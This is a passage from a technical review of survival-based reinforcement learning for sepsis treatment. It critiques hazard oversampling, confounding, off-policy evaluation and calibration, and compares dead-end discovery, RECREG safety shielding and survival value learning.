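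1. Turn each hour of each stay into a state. Nanayakkara used 41 numbers, including age, vital signs, organ-failure scores and blood tests. Some of them came from networks that Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, had trained to estimate what the chart does not show directly, such as the resistance of the blood vessels, and to summarise past laboratory results.
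2. Train a classifier to predict, from the state and the action, whether the patient will die within the next hour. Its output is the estimated hazard.
3. Set up a deep Q-learning program with the survival update, so that one minus this hazard replaces the constant discount and the targets are 1 in release states and 0 in death states.
4. Train the network by repeatedly drawing recorded hours and moving its outputs towards their targets. A second copy of the network, which changes more slowly, supplies the next state's values, so that the targets do not jump with every update.
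5. In each state, recommend the action with the highest value.

Nanayakkara used a version of deep Q-learning called C51, which predicts a distribution of returns instead of only their mean. For each action, the network assigns probabilities to 51 evenly spaced values, here from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. If a target lies between two of these values, the program splits its probability between them so that the mean stays the same. The mean of the distribution is the survival Q-value, so C51 does not change the objective.

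### The records and the comparison

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Nanayakkara selected 18,472 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,828 died in the unit, and excluded those who died in the hospital after leaving the unit. The stays contain 2,596,604 hourly steps, or about 141 hours per patient. Each of the nine actions combined one of three fluid levels with one of three vasopressor levels: none, a lower dose or a higher dose. The cutoff between lower and higher vasopressor doses was 0.15 micrograms of norepinephrine, or its equivalent, per kilogram of body weight per minute.

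For comparison, Nanayakkara trained the same C51 program with a reward of +1 for release and −1 for death and a constant discount of 0.999 per hour. With both objectives, the recommended treatments changed from one pass through the data to the next, so Nanayakkara averaged the predictions of the networks saved after the fifth, sixth and seventh passes. Averaging makes the results less erratic, but training had not settled on one policy.

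### Oversampled deaths and inflated hazards

Q-learning used batches of 124 states. Only 0.07 per cent of the hourly states are death states, so only about one in 12 random batches of that size contains a death. To show the hazard classifier more deaths, Nanayakkara first drew a patient, favouring those who had died, and then drew one hour from that patient's stay. If the patient had died, the hour drawn was the final one with probability one half and a random one otherwise.

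Oversampling rare events is a standard technique. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the example of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. Researchers can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs and lose little information, because each war is more informative than each peaceful pair. But a model fitted to such a sample predicts war at the sample's inflated rate, so researchers have to correct its probabilities to match the full data.

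If π is the true share of deaths and ρ their share in the training sample, the conversion, which Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives in a general form, is

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{h\,\dfrac{\pi}{\rho}}{h\,\dfrac{\pi}{\rho} + (1-h)\,\dfrac{1-\pi}{1-\rho}}$$

where h is the classifier's output. The formula divides the odds of death by a constant, the factor by which the sampling raised them.

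Nanayakkara does not say what share of the draws came from patients who had died. Even at their natural share of 9.9 per cent, final hours would make up 4.9 per cent of the sample, which multiplies the odds of death by 74. If half the draws came from them, the figure would be 25 per cent and the factor 473. A classifier that fitted its sample perfectly would then give these hazards:

| True hourly hazard | Output if 9.9% of draws are patients who died | Output if 50% are |
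|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 0.0007 | 0.049 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

A patient with a true hazard of 0.0001 has a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 hours. With the uncorrected hazards, the chance appears to be 48 per cent in one case and 1 per cent in the other.

Nanayakkara reports no correction and no comparison of the predicted hazards with observed death rates. If the program used the classifier's raw output, its values were far too low to be survival probabilities. At an hourly hazard of 0.045, release in two days would be valued at only 0.11, even for a patient in almost no danger. The agent would then favour quick releases over safe ones, the distortion the variable discount was meant to remove.

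The standard formula would not fully correct these hazards. King and Zeng point out that it requires random selection within each class, here the deaths and the other hours, and that sampling in several stages needs other methods. Nanayakkara's sampling has two stages, and it also favours the earlier hours of patients who later died. Suppose that half the draws are from patients who died and every stay lasts 140 hours. The final hours of those patients are then oversampled about 140 times relative to their other hours, and about 640 times relative to the hours of survivors. The sampling therefore inflates the hazard most in states that mainly survivors pass through, and it can even reverse which of two states has the higher hazard. For example, a true hazard of 0.01 among patients who all die later becomes 0.59, while a hazard of 0.004 among patients who otherwise survive becomes 0.72. The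 probability of drawing each hour is known, so a better solution is to weight each example by the inverse of that probability.

Rebalancing is also unlikely to help. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that logistic regression models trained on rebalanced data ranked patients no better than models trained on the original data, and strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes similar results for machine-learning algorithms and for 1,566 prediction models built on four health databases. It adds that recalibrating a model afterwards does not always correct the estimates. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, likewise warn against relying on Platt scaling, a common recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve to the model's outputs.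 Liu is more optimistic, having found in tests on five public datasets that recalibration on held-out data removed most of the error, although the models were tree ensembles, not neural networks. For a hazard model with 1,828 deaths to learn from, it is probably safest to train on the original proportions and accept slower training.

### Separation of survivors and non-survivors

Nanayakkara compared the two programs by averaging the values of all nine actions in each state and plotting the averages separately for survivors and patients who died. The survival Q-values differed clearly between the groups. With the ±1 rewards, the median value in the 24 hours before death was still above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, as if most of the dying patients were likely to recover. Nanayakkara concluded that the survival values matched clinical intuition better and seemed to show the risk of death in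 advance.

The plots are less informative than they seem, because Nanayakkara rescaled each program's values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Suppose a program's values run from 0.85 to 0.99, with an average of 0.90 for dying patients and 0.98 for survivors. Rescaling changes these averages to 0.36 and 0.93, which makes the gap look wide even though the program gave the dying patients an average survival chance of 90 per cent. Rescaling also hides any general overestimate of the hazard. The average unscaled value at admission would have been informative, since it could be compared with the actual survival rate of about 90 per cent.

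The discount can hardly explain why the comparison program did so badly near death. At 0.999 per hour, it reduces the weight of an outcome 24 hours away by only 2.4 per cent. A patient certain to die within a day under any treatment would have a true value between −1 and −0.976, at the bottom of the scale. The high values must have another cause, such as slow learning from rare deaths, the rescaling, or an assumption built into the estimates that better treatment would have saved these patients.

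Oversampling is a likely reason for the difference between the programs. The survival program used hazards from a classifier trained on oversampled deaths, and the comparison program did not. In an earlier study of the same database, Nanayakkara and colleagues sampled deaths and the hours before them more often during Q-learning itself, and found that the values then identified risky states better, even with conventional rewards. Nanayakkara mentions this kind of sampling as a way to make the values more realistic, but did not use it in the comparison. Nanayakkara also does not mention a held-out group of patients, so the classifier may have memorised some of the deaths.

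Nanayakkara's study lacks the most useful comparison, which is with an undiscounted program that has rewards of 1 and 0 and runs on the same records. That program has the same objective, so the comparison would have shown whether the hazards improve learning. The comparison program in the study differs in its discount, its reward for death, the range of values that C51 can represent and its lack of a hazard model, so we cannot tell which of these differences produced the better separation.

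### Treatments recommended by the method

Among patients who died, the survival program recommended vasopressors about as often as clinicians gave them, and both rates fell as death approached. The comparison program recommended them more often towards the end, as did the programs in the earlier study. Nanayakkara and colleagues had suggested that clinicians' use falls because families and doctors decide to stop life-sustaining treatment. The survival program had no information about such decisions, so Nanayakkara could not explain why its recommendations also fell and left the question to future work.

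If clinicians gave fewer vasopressors because the family had chosen comfort care, a program that tries to save the patient should not do the same. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the program had learned good treatment. The plot also shows only whether patients received vasopressors, not how much. An appendix table gives the share of all states in which the program recommended each of the nine actions, and adding up its rows shows a much larger difference from clinicians:

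| Treatment | Survival Q-learning | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| No fluids or vasopressors | 59.9% | 27.8% |
| Any fluids | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| Any vasopressor | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| Higher dose of vasopressor | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| Higher dose of both | 0.01% | 4.4% |

The program recommended vasopressors slightly more often than clinicians gave them, but very rarely at the higher dose. It recommended fluids about half as often as clinicians gave them, and almost never recommended the higher dose of both, which clinicians gave in one state out of 23.

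Some of this restraint could be justified. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients suffer from fluid overload, which can cause respiratory failure. Many of the differences may also matter little. One hour without treatment does a stable patient little harm because the agent can correct it in the next, so the nine values are close together and small errors decide which is highest. The objective does not break such ties in favour of doing less. But in the earlier study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, giving nothing was consistently the worse choice for the sickest patients. The two methods were trained on largely the same records but gave different results for treatment near death, and neither study can show which is right.

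### Confounding by severity

A more worrying explanation is what epidemiologists call confounding by severity, which makes treatment look harmful in the records. Doctors give more fluids and vasopressors to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. If the recorded state omits some of what the doctor saw, the learner attributes some of the extra deaths to the treatment.

Suppose 2,000 patients have the same recorded state. Half are mildly ill, with an hourly hazard of 0.001 without treatment, and half are severely ill, with a hazard of 0.02. The treatment halves the hazard for everyone. Doctors can tell the groups apart at the bedside, and treat 10 per cent of the mild cases and 90 per cent of the severe ones. The expected deaths in the next hour are

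- among the 1,000 treated patients, 100 × 0.0005 + 900 × 0.01 = 9.05
- among the 1,000 untreated patients, 900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.9

A perfectly calibrated hazard model would therefore give 0.009 with treatment and 0.003 without it, so the treatment would appear to triple the risk of death when it actually halves it. More records would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and correcting for the sampling of deaths would not change which hazard is higher. Changing the objective would not help either, because a program with ±1 rewards learns from the same misleading outcomes.

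Liu and colleagues found this bias in 21,189 MIMIC-III stays of sepsis patients, which they divided into four-hour steps, with rewards of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. When they grouped patients into states by their raw measurements, many states contained patients with and without septic shock, and doctors had given the two groups very different doses of vasopressor. A program that learns from such states recommends too little treatment. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting each measurement by how strongly it was related to treatments and outcomes before grouping the patients. Patients in the same state then received more similar doses, which suggests that the new states captured more of what the doctors had seen.

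Even their improved model gave the clinicians' actual treatment about the same value as a policy of never giving vasopressors and giving as little fluid as possible. This is far more likely to mean that the bias remained than that intensive-care treatment for sepsis achieves almost nothing.

Nanayakkara's states contain more detail than a set of 200 clusters, including estimates of cardiovascular function and a summary of past laboratory tests. This should reduce confounding, but doctors also act on information the state omits, such as a patient's appearance or the source of the infection. Withdrawing treatment near death creates a bias in the opposite direction to confounding by severity, because patients who die soon after treatment stops raise the recorded hazard of doing nothing. If confounding by severity were the stronger bias, we would expect the program to use high doses rarely, as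 it does. The study has no test that could distinguish this explanation from a real benefit of lower doses.

### Why the policy has no score

Nanayakkara did not estimate how many patients would survive under the learned policy, and explicitly did not claim that it was better than clinicians or earlier programs. One reason was that the usual methods of off-policy evaluation, which estimate one policy's value from records of another, assume a fixed reward. Tan and colleagues raised the same objection to comparing sepsis policies trained on different rewards, and instead checked whether patients did better when their doctors had acted more like the policy.

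When survival is the goal, a simple solution to this difficulty is to compare policies by their probability of a safe ending, whatever rewards they were trained on. Scoring release as 1 and death as 0, without discounting, would have put both of Nanayakkara's policies on the same scale.

The harder problem is that the estimates are unreliable. Importance sampling, a common method, gives more weight to stays in which the doctors acted as the policy would have. If the policy always recommends a single action, a stay counts only if the doctors chose the same action in every hour. Even if they agreed with the policy 90 per cent of the time, independently from hour to hour, the chance of a complete match over 141 hours would be about 1 in 3 million, and there were only 18,472 stays. The shares in the appendix table show that the program and the clinicians actually agreed in at most 59 per cent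 of states.

A bad policy can also receive a good score. Nanayakkara and colleagues give the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so their stays get a weight near zero and most of the deaths disappear from the estimate. A survival program that recommends no treatment in 60 per cent of states could benefit from the same flaw, so a high score would have been weak evidence that its policy was good.

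Nanayakkara called the results preliminary and named several limitations. The experiments did not measure the uncertainty in the network's value estimates, which Nanayakkara considers essential in any tool for clinical decisions. The training method was also not designed for fixed records. A program that always picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to select actions whose values are overestimated, especially rare ones, and with fixed records it cannot try those actions and correct the estimates. Nanayakkara suggested adding an algorithm that keeps the policy close to what doctors did, and testing the method on simulated patients, provided that they resemble real ones.

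### Sepsis policies in 2025 and 2026

Later work has used similar names for different objectives. *Counterfactual Survival Q-learning via Buckley-James Boosting* (2025) maximises how long patients live and accounts for patients whose follow-up ends before they die. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to reach goals, so it learns the hazard of success instead of death. Neither paper repeats Nanayakkara's experiment.

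A recent result seems to count against using survival as the only reward. *medR* compared several rewards on 7,501 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. A policy trained only on the outcome agreed with clinicians in 25.4 per cent of surviving patients' time steps, while one trained on changes in the SOFA score agreed in 27.5 per cent. In an importance-sampling estimate, the outcome-only policy scored −45 and the SOFA policy −13. *medR* attributes the difference to noise in single outcomes, since a robust patient can survive poor treatment and a very sick one can die despite good treatment.

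The noise is real, but the importance-sampling estimate scored policies on a reward written by a language model, not on survival. It therefore tested the outcome-only policy on a goal it was not trained for. Clinicians scored −54.5, below every learned policy. The experiment is better evidence that learning from rare outcomes is hard than that survival is the wrong goal. That difficulty gives some support to Nanayakkara's approach, because a good hazard model provides information at every step without changing the objective.

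In OVISS, the most prominent recent study, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure. They studied more than 14,000 patients and tested the policy on three external datasets. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the policy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. The estimated odds of death under the policy were 19 per cent lower.

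Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praised the external tests but considered the estimated benefit larger than expected. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, although they tested the drugs and not this timing. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if it were associated with both vasopressin and death by a risk ratio of 1.46. Murray and colleagues name several candidates missing from the data, such as antibiotic choice and control of the source of infection.

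They also criticised the rewards, which gave −20 for death and +1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Repeated small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death, so they recommended a further analysis in which the penalty for death always outweighs the other rewards. Survival Q-learning avoids this problem because it has no intermediate rewards. But unlike OVISS, Nanayakkara's study has no external validation and no estimate of how much confounding would overturn its result.

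*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sets out a sequence of tests for such policies. Researchers first justify the objective and check whether the records can support the comparison. They then estimate the policy's value with several methods, test it under changed conditions, try it prospectively and monitor it after deployment. Nanayakkara's study makes a good case for its objective but does not establish that the records can support the comparison or estimate the policy's value. Zhao also warns that algorithms that stay close to the doctors' behaviour cannot correct confounding, so Nanayakkara's proposed improvement would not solve that problem.

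A randomised trial avoids confounding because it assigns treatments by chance rather than by the patient's condition. The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when a patient's norepinephrine-equivalent dose reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and each hospital later switches to the other threshold. Doctors can still depart from the assigned threshold for individual patients. The trial compares two simple rules rather than a learned policy, but a survival Q-learning policy would need a similar test before anyone could say it saves lives.

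## What the learned values mean and how to check them

Suppose a survival Q-learning program assigns a value of 0.9 to giving a patient fluids. If the value is right, 90% of patients in the same recorded state would leave the unit alive, provided they received fluids now and a particular policy chose all their later treatments. The value can't be interpreted without knowing which policy that is.

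### The policy behind the number

Nanayakkara's program learns the value of the best policy, which can be considerably higher than that of the policy a hospital actually follows. Suppose a hospital chooses between the fast and slow treatments of the earlier example by tossing a coin every morning. Its survival probability V satisfies V = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.18 + 0.80V), which gives 0.817. The values of today's treatment are then:

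| Treatment today | If the hospital tosses a coin on later days | If the best policy follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Slow | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Both values for the slow treatment are correct, but only 0.83 is a forecast for a patient in this hospital. The 0.90 applies to a patient whose doctors choose the best treatment on every later day, which ordinary care does not guarantee.

A difference between two values in the same column is a difference in absolute risk. Choosing the slow treatment today saves 10 more patients in every 100 if the hospital follows the best policy afterwards, or about 3 more if it goes back to tossing a coin tomorrow. Doctors can weigh this difference directly against a treatment's side effects.

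Differences between discounted values cannot be read this way, because they mix the chance of success with the delay. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) separates the two for robots that have to reach a goal. The value it analyses is the average discount at the time of arrival, with γ = 0.999 per step, and a robot that has not arrived after 1,000 steps is counted as arriving then. The paper compares two actions that both take exactly 200 steps when they succeed. One succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts and has a value of 0.77, while the other succeeds in 10 per cent and has a value of 0.41. A difference of 80 percentage points in success rate therefore becomes a difference of 0.36 in value. An action that always succeeds but takes 257 steps would also have a value of 0.77, so the value alone cannot distinguish failure from delay.

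### Dead-end discovery

The value of the best policy describes care that the patients in the records mostly did not receive. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, therefore aimed to identify treatments to avoid. They argued that a fixed set of records may show this, but cannot show which treatment is best because doctors never tried most of the alternatives.

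The method looks for dead ends, which are states from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. It also looks for rescue states, from which the right choices are certain to lead to recovery, though poor treatment can take a patient out of a rescue state.

The method learns two Q-functions from the same records, both without a discount. Q_D comes from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, and Q_R from a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else. With the best later treatment, −Q_D is the minimum probability of death after an action, and Q_R is the maximum probability of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues split the minimum probability of death into three parts:

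$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = F_D(s,a) + P_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a)$$

F_D is the hazard. P_D is the probability that the patient enters a dead end, and M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both the hazard and a dead end but dies later despite the best treatment.

A state is a dead end exactly when Q_D* is −1 for every action. With finitely many states and actions, some threshold above −1 separates the actions certain to lead to death or a dead end from all the others. But the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities and may lie very close to −1. Learned values also contain errors, so Fatemi and colleagues use Q_R, which should be 0 in a dead end, as a second check.

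They also propose a limit on how often a policy may choose a dangerous action. If an action leads to immediate death or a dead end with probability λ or more, the policy should choose it with probability 1 − λ at most. A treatment that does so 80 per cent of the time would get no more than 20 per cent of the choices. Nobody can observe F_D and P_D directly, but their sum never exceeds −Q_D*, so a policy meets the requirement for every λ if it obeys

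$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

This works even if some of the learned values are inaccurate, as long as the values of dead ends are right, no value is positive, and no value is higher than the one the Bellman equation would compute from the others. A dead end leads only to death or to other dead ends, so its value does not depend on the rest of the table. In this sense, learning to avoid bad treatments is easier than learning to find the best ones.

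However, the rule has odd consequences as a constraint on a whole policy. In the example, it allows the slow treatment at most 90 per cent of the time and the fast one at most 80. A hospital that obeyed it would have to give the fast treatment at least 10 per cent of the time, which would lower survival from 90 to 86 per cent. In a dead end, the limit is zero for every action, so no policy can obey the rule. Fatemi and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on exploration, in which an agent has to try various actions to learn. In medicine it makes more sense as a warning about individual treatments, which is how they used the values on patient records.

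The first test of the method was a toy problem called Life-Gate. An agent moves around a grid with life gates and death gates, and observes only its own position. In the open squares, a drift pushes it to the right with probability 0.4, whatever it does. In another region, every square is a dead end because the agent's actions have no effect. It moves right with probability 0.7 and stays put with probability 0.3 until it reaches a death gate. Apart from a few squares where training had not finished, Q-learning gave a Q_D of −1 only to the dead ends, all of which had a Q_R of 0. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 identified most of the dead ends, and a threshold of −0.2 could have served as an early warning in nearby squares. Discounting would have made these values misleading. With γ = 0.95, a dead end ten squares from a death gate would have a value of about −0.51, as if the agent still had an even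 chance of avoiding death.

### Flags in sepsis records

Fatemi and colleagues then applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. Each step covered four hours, and the possible treatments were 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. One neural network summarised the patient's history as a state, and two others learned Q_D and Q_R. A treatment received a red flag if its Q_D was below −0.25 and its Q_R was below 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag were −0.15 and 0.85. States were flagged the same way, using the median value of the 25 treatments, which is less sensitive to extreme errors than the highest value.

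The table shows how often red flags appeared among the patients held out for testing.

| Hours before the end of the record | Treatments, patients who died | Treatments, survivors | States, patients who died | States, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Red flags lasting more than eight hours occurred in 32.6 per cent of the patients who died and 0.5 per cent of survivors. Of the patients who died, 89.3 per cent had no flag during their first eight hours, so most did not seem beyond help on arrival.

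The flags clearly help predict who will die, but there is much less evidence that they mark dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues concluded that 2.7 per cent of the patients who died were on unavoidable dead-end trajectories up to 48 hours before death. But a red flag requires an estimated minimum risk of death of only 25 per cent, and in a dead end that risk is 100 per cent. Their analysis of patients around their first flag, red or yellow, covered 77 who survived and 74 who died, so about half survived after being flagged. They also chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients, which probably makes the false alarm rate look lower than it would be in new patients.

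Death here means the last entry in the record of a patient who died. That entry may come hours or days before biological death and may reflect a decision to stop treatment, so some apparent dead ends may result from such decisions.

At the first flag, the treatment doctors gave had a lower value than the five best-rated of the 25, which Fatemi and colleagues took as a sign that better treatments were available. This comparison depends on the same networks, and confounding by severity affects it too. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to exclude patients from treatment. If doctors stopped treating flagged patients, more of them would die, and later records would seem to confirm the flags.

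### When the two functions should agree

If every stay ends in recovery or death, minimising the probability of death is the same as maximising that of recovery, so

$$Q_R^*(s,a) = 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

The red-flag thresholds, −0.25 for Q_D and 0.75 for Q_R, also satisfy this equation, so two exact functions would flag the same treatments. In the test data, 24 hours before the end of the records of patients who died, Q_D was past its threshold for 16.3 per cent of treatments, Q_R for 16.7 per cent, and both for 12.2 per cent. The networks therefore agreed on fewer than three in five of the treatments that at least one of them flagged. Among survivors, they agreed on about a third.

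A Q_R above 1 + Q_D must be an error, because no policy can make the probabilities of recovery and death add up to more than 1. A Q_R below 1 + Q_D may also be an error, but it can be correct if some runs reach neither recovery nor death. In the earlier example of a doctor who can wait or operate, the minimum probability of death is 0 because the doctor can wait forever, but the maximum probability of recovery is only 1/2. Records that stop when a patient moves to another hospital can create the same gap.

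Agreement between the functions is weaker evidence. Both networks learn from the same records, so confounding can distort them in the same way. Overestimation also raises Q_R and 1 + Q_D together.

### Why a learned value may not be a probability

Overestimation comes from the maximum in the Q-learning target. Suppose nine treatments each save 90 per cent of patients in some state, and the records contain 100 patients for each treatment. The observed survival rates will scatter around 90 per cent with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the highest of the nine will average about 94 per cent. Q-learning takes this highest rate as the value of the state and passes the overestimate back to earlier states, where another maximum can add to it.

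Fatemi and colleagues used double Q-learning, which reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and estimating that action's value with another. If the two networks' errors are partly independent, the second network gives a more realistic value to a treatment that the first overestimates. They expected the remaining overestimation to make the method miss some dangerous states rather than raise false alarms.

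Nanayakkara points out that a program can overestimate its values and still rank the actions correctly. A correct ranking is less likely when some treatments are rare. If all 50 patients who received a treatment survived, its observed death rate is zero, but a treatment that kills 5 per cent of patients would produce the same record about one time in 13.

Oversampling deaths has the opposite effect. For every 62 steps drawn at random, Fatemi and colleagues added two final steps of patients who died. If the average record had 15 steps, each death then appeared about six times as often as it should. A true risk of 5 per cent of dying in the next four hours would look like 24 per cent, almost enough for a red flag. The two biases do not necessarily cancel out, and they may affect different states.

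*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves that if a model's estimated probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most α for any event, then its probabilities for events over t steps are wrong by at most αt. To guarantee an error below 5 percentage points in a survival probability over a stay of 141 hours, α must be below 0.00035, half the share of death states in Nanayakkara's records. This is the worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But patients often stay in similar states for days, and a network that underestimates the hazard in one of those states may well do so in all of them.

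Limiting the output to the range from 0 to 1, as Nanayakkara's program did, prevents impossible values, but values within that range can still be wrong. If an agent can wait forever, the values in a table may be too high even when they satisfy the Bellman equation exactly.

### Testing calibration

A program is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom it gives a survival probability near 0.9, about 90 per cent should survive. Records allow a direct test of this for one policy, the one that the doctors followed:

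1. Set some patients aside before training anything, including the hazard model and any network that builds the states.
2. Learn the value of the doctors' own policy from the other patients. In the update, the next recorded action takes the place of the best next action.
3. Pick one hour from each held-out stay, such as the first. All the hours of a stay share one outcome, so counting every hour would exaggerate the size of the sample and give long stays more weight.
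4. Group the patients by predicted value, and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who left alive.

A fifth of Nanayakkara's patients would be about 3,700, or 370 in each of ten groups. In a group with 90 per cent survival, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points, so the test could detect errors larger than about 3 points.

The hazard model can be tested even more simply, by adding up its predictions over all the held-out hours. The total should be close to the number of deaths, which for a fifth of the patients is about 366, with a standard error of about 19. The totals should also match for each treatment and at each level of predicted risk, because predictions that are too high for some patients and too low for others can cancel out in the overall total.

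Besides checking calibration, one has to check that patients with higher values survive more often. A program that gave every patient a value of 0.90 at admission would pass the calibration test on these records without distinguishing patients in danger from the rest.

The same test does not work for the best policy. In the hospital that tosses a coin, about 82 per cent of patients survive, so the test would make the best policy's correct value of 0.90 look 8 percentage points too high and a wrong value of 0.82 look accurate. The observed survival rate can only show that the values are too low. If the state includes everything that the doctors acted on, the best policy does at least as well as theirs, so an average value clearly below the observed survival rate must be wrong. An average above it may come from a better policy or from overestimation.

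More records do not help if doctors never did what the policy recommends. Suppose every patient in severe shock received vasopressors. The records would be the same whether 20 or 95 per cent of these patients would have survived without them, so nobody could determine the true figure from the records alone. If some doctors did choose the recommended action, analysts can at least check the value of that action followed by ordinary care, such as the 0.83 for a day of the slow treatment. But this check does not detect confounding.

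### Blocking actions with a high estimated risk

With simulated agents, researchers can run the new policy and count its failures. They can also use the learned probabilities to decide which actions to allow. RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, trains a task policy to maximise an ordinary reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

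The estimate assumes that the backup policy will take over. An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimated the risk assuming the agent would continue with its current mixture of task and recovery actions. This can make an action look dangerous even if the backup policy could still bring the agent to safety, so Recovery RL blocks more actions than necessary.

RECREG blocks a dangerous action, whereas the limit of 1 + Q_D only makes it rarer. With a threshold of 0.15, RECREG would always block the fast treatment and always allow the slow one. With a threshold of 0.05, it would block both, and the backup policy would make every decision.

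According to Goodall and Belardinelli's first theorem, the total probability of a violation is at most ε if the thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. This bound leaves out the risk the agent runs if the backup policy is in control at the beginning. Suppose ε is 0.10 and there are two steps, each with a threshold of 0.05. In the first step, every action fails with probability 0.09, so the program rejects the proposal and the backup policy acts. In the second step, a risk-free action is available, but the task policy proposes one that fails with probability 0.049, and the program allows it. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049, or about 0.135, which exceeds ε. A correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the thresholds. The theorem holds as stated if the backup policy is certain to keep the agent safe from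 the start.

Dividing ε equally among the steps makes the agent very cautious. If ε is 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, the threshold for each step is 0.001 per cent. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest keeping a running budget instead. After each step, the program subtracts only the immediate risk of that step, then divides the remainder by the probability of surviving it. From a budget of 0.05, a step with an immediate risk of 0.01 leaves (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.04.

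RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method with a formal guarantee, on four problems with known transition probabilities. The required safety probabilities ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. RECREG fell short once, reaching 0.951 instead of the required 0.96, but the reported uncertainty was 0.009. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for video games and simulated robots that tests each proposed action in a learned model of the environment, so its estimates depend on how accurate that model is.

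### "Survival" as not yet reaching a goal

Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, use the word survival in a different sense. Their method, survival value learning, is for agents that have to reach a goal, and "survival" means that the agent has not reached it yet. The hazard is the probability of arriving at a given step if the agent has not arrived before. High survival is therefore bad, and the value of a state is

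$$V = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(T > t)$$

where T is the arrival time. Apart from the minus sign, this is the discounted number of steps that the agent spends waiting. With a 20 per cent chance of arriving at each step and γ = 0.95, the value is −0.8/(1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about −3.3.

The method fits the hazards for all future steps to recorded runs. A run that reaches the goal gives an exact arrival time, while one that stops before the goal shows only that arrival would have taken longer than the run lasted. The program can also treat any state along a run as a goal in hindsight, so even a failed run gives many arrival times. Because the method learns from observed times and not from its own estimates, taking a maximum cannot spread chance overestimates from one state to the next.

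In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, survival value learning reached the goal in 81 per cent of attempts. A method that built its policy in the same way but learned its values from other estimates reached it in 12 per cent. On a task in which a four-legged robot had to combine pieces of different recorded runs, survival value learning did worse, with 31 per cent against 67. A likely reason is that arrival times observed within single runs contain no information about how to join one run to another.

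The single value V still mixes the chance of arriving with the delay. The full distribution of arrival times separates them by giving the probability of arriving by any deadline, and one can test the calibration of each probability separately.

The method cannot yet handle deaths correctly, because it assumes that the reason a run stops is unrelated to when the agent would have arrived. Suppose release is the goal, and the program treats deaths under the slow treatment as runs that stopped early. It would estimate that 18 per cent of the patients still in the unit are released each day, and assume that those who died would have been released at the same rate. It would therefore predict that every patient eventually goes home, although 10 per cent die. Tiofack and colleagues acknowledge that such failures require a model of competing risks, which treats arrival and failure as separate events,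 and leave this to future work.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies a related error in contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates the share of its discounted future that an agent will spend in each state. When a failure ends an episode, the rest of that future is missing, so making the shares add up to 1 overstates the goal's share.

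## Graded violations and a task reward alongside survival

The survival recursion has one reward, for a safe ending, and one kind of failure, which stops the process. Many tasks do not fit this. A self-driving taxi earns a fare on every trip, and a walking robot can overload a joint without falling over. Researchers have extended the variable discount to such tasks by keeping the ordinary rewards along the way and letting lesser violations lower the discount by varying amounts.

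### Learning when an overseer will stop the agent

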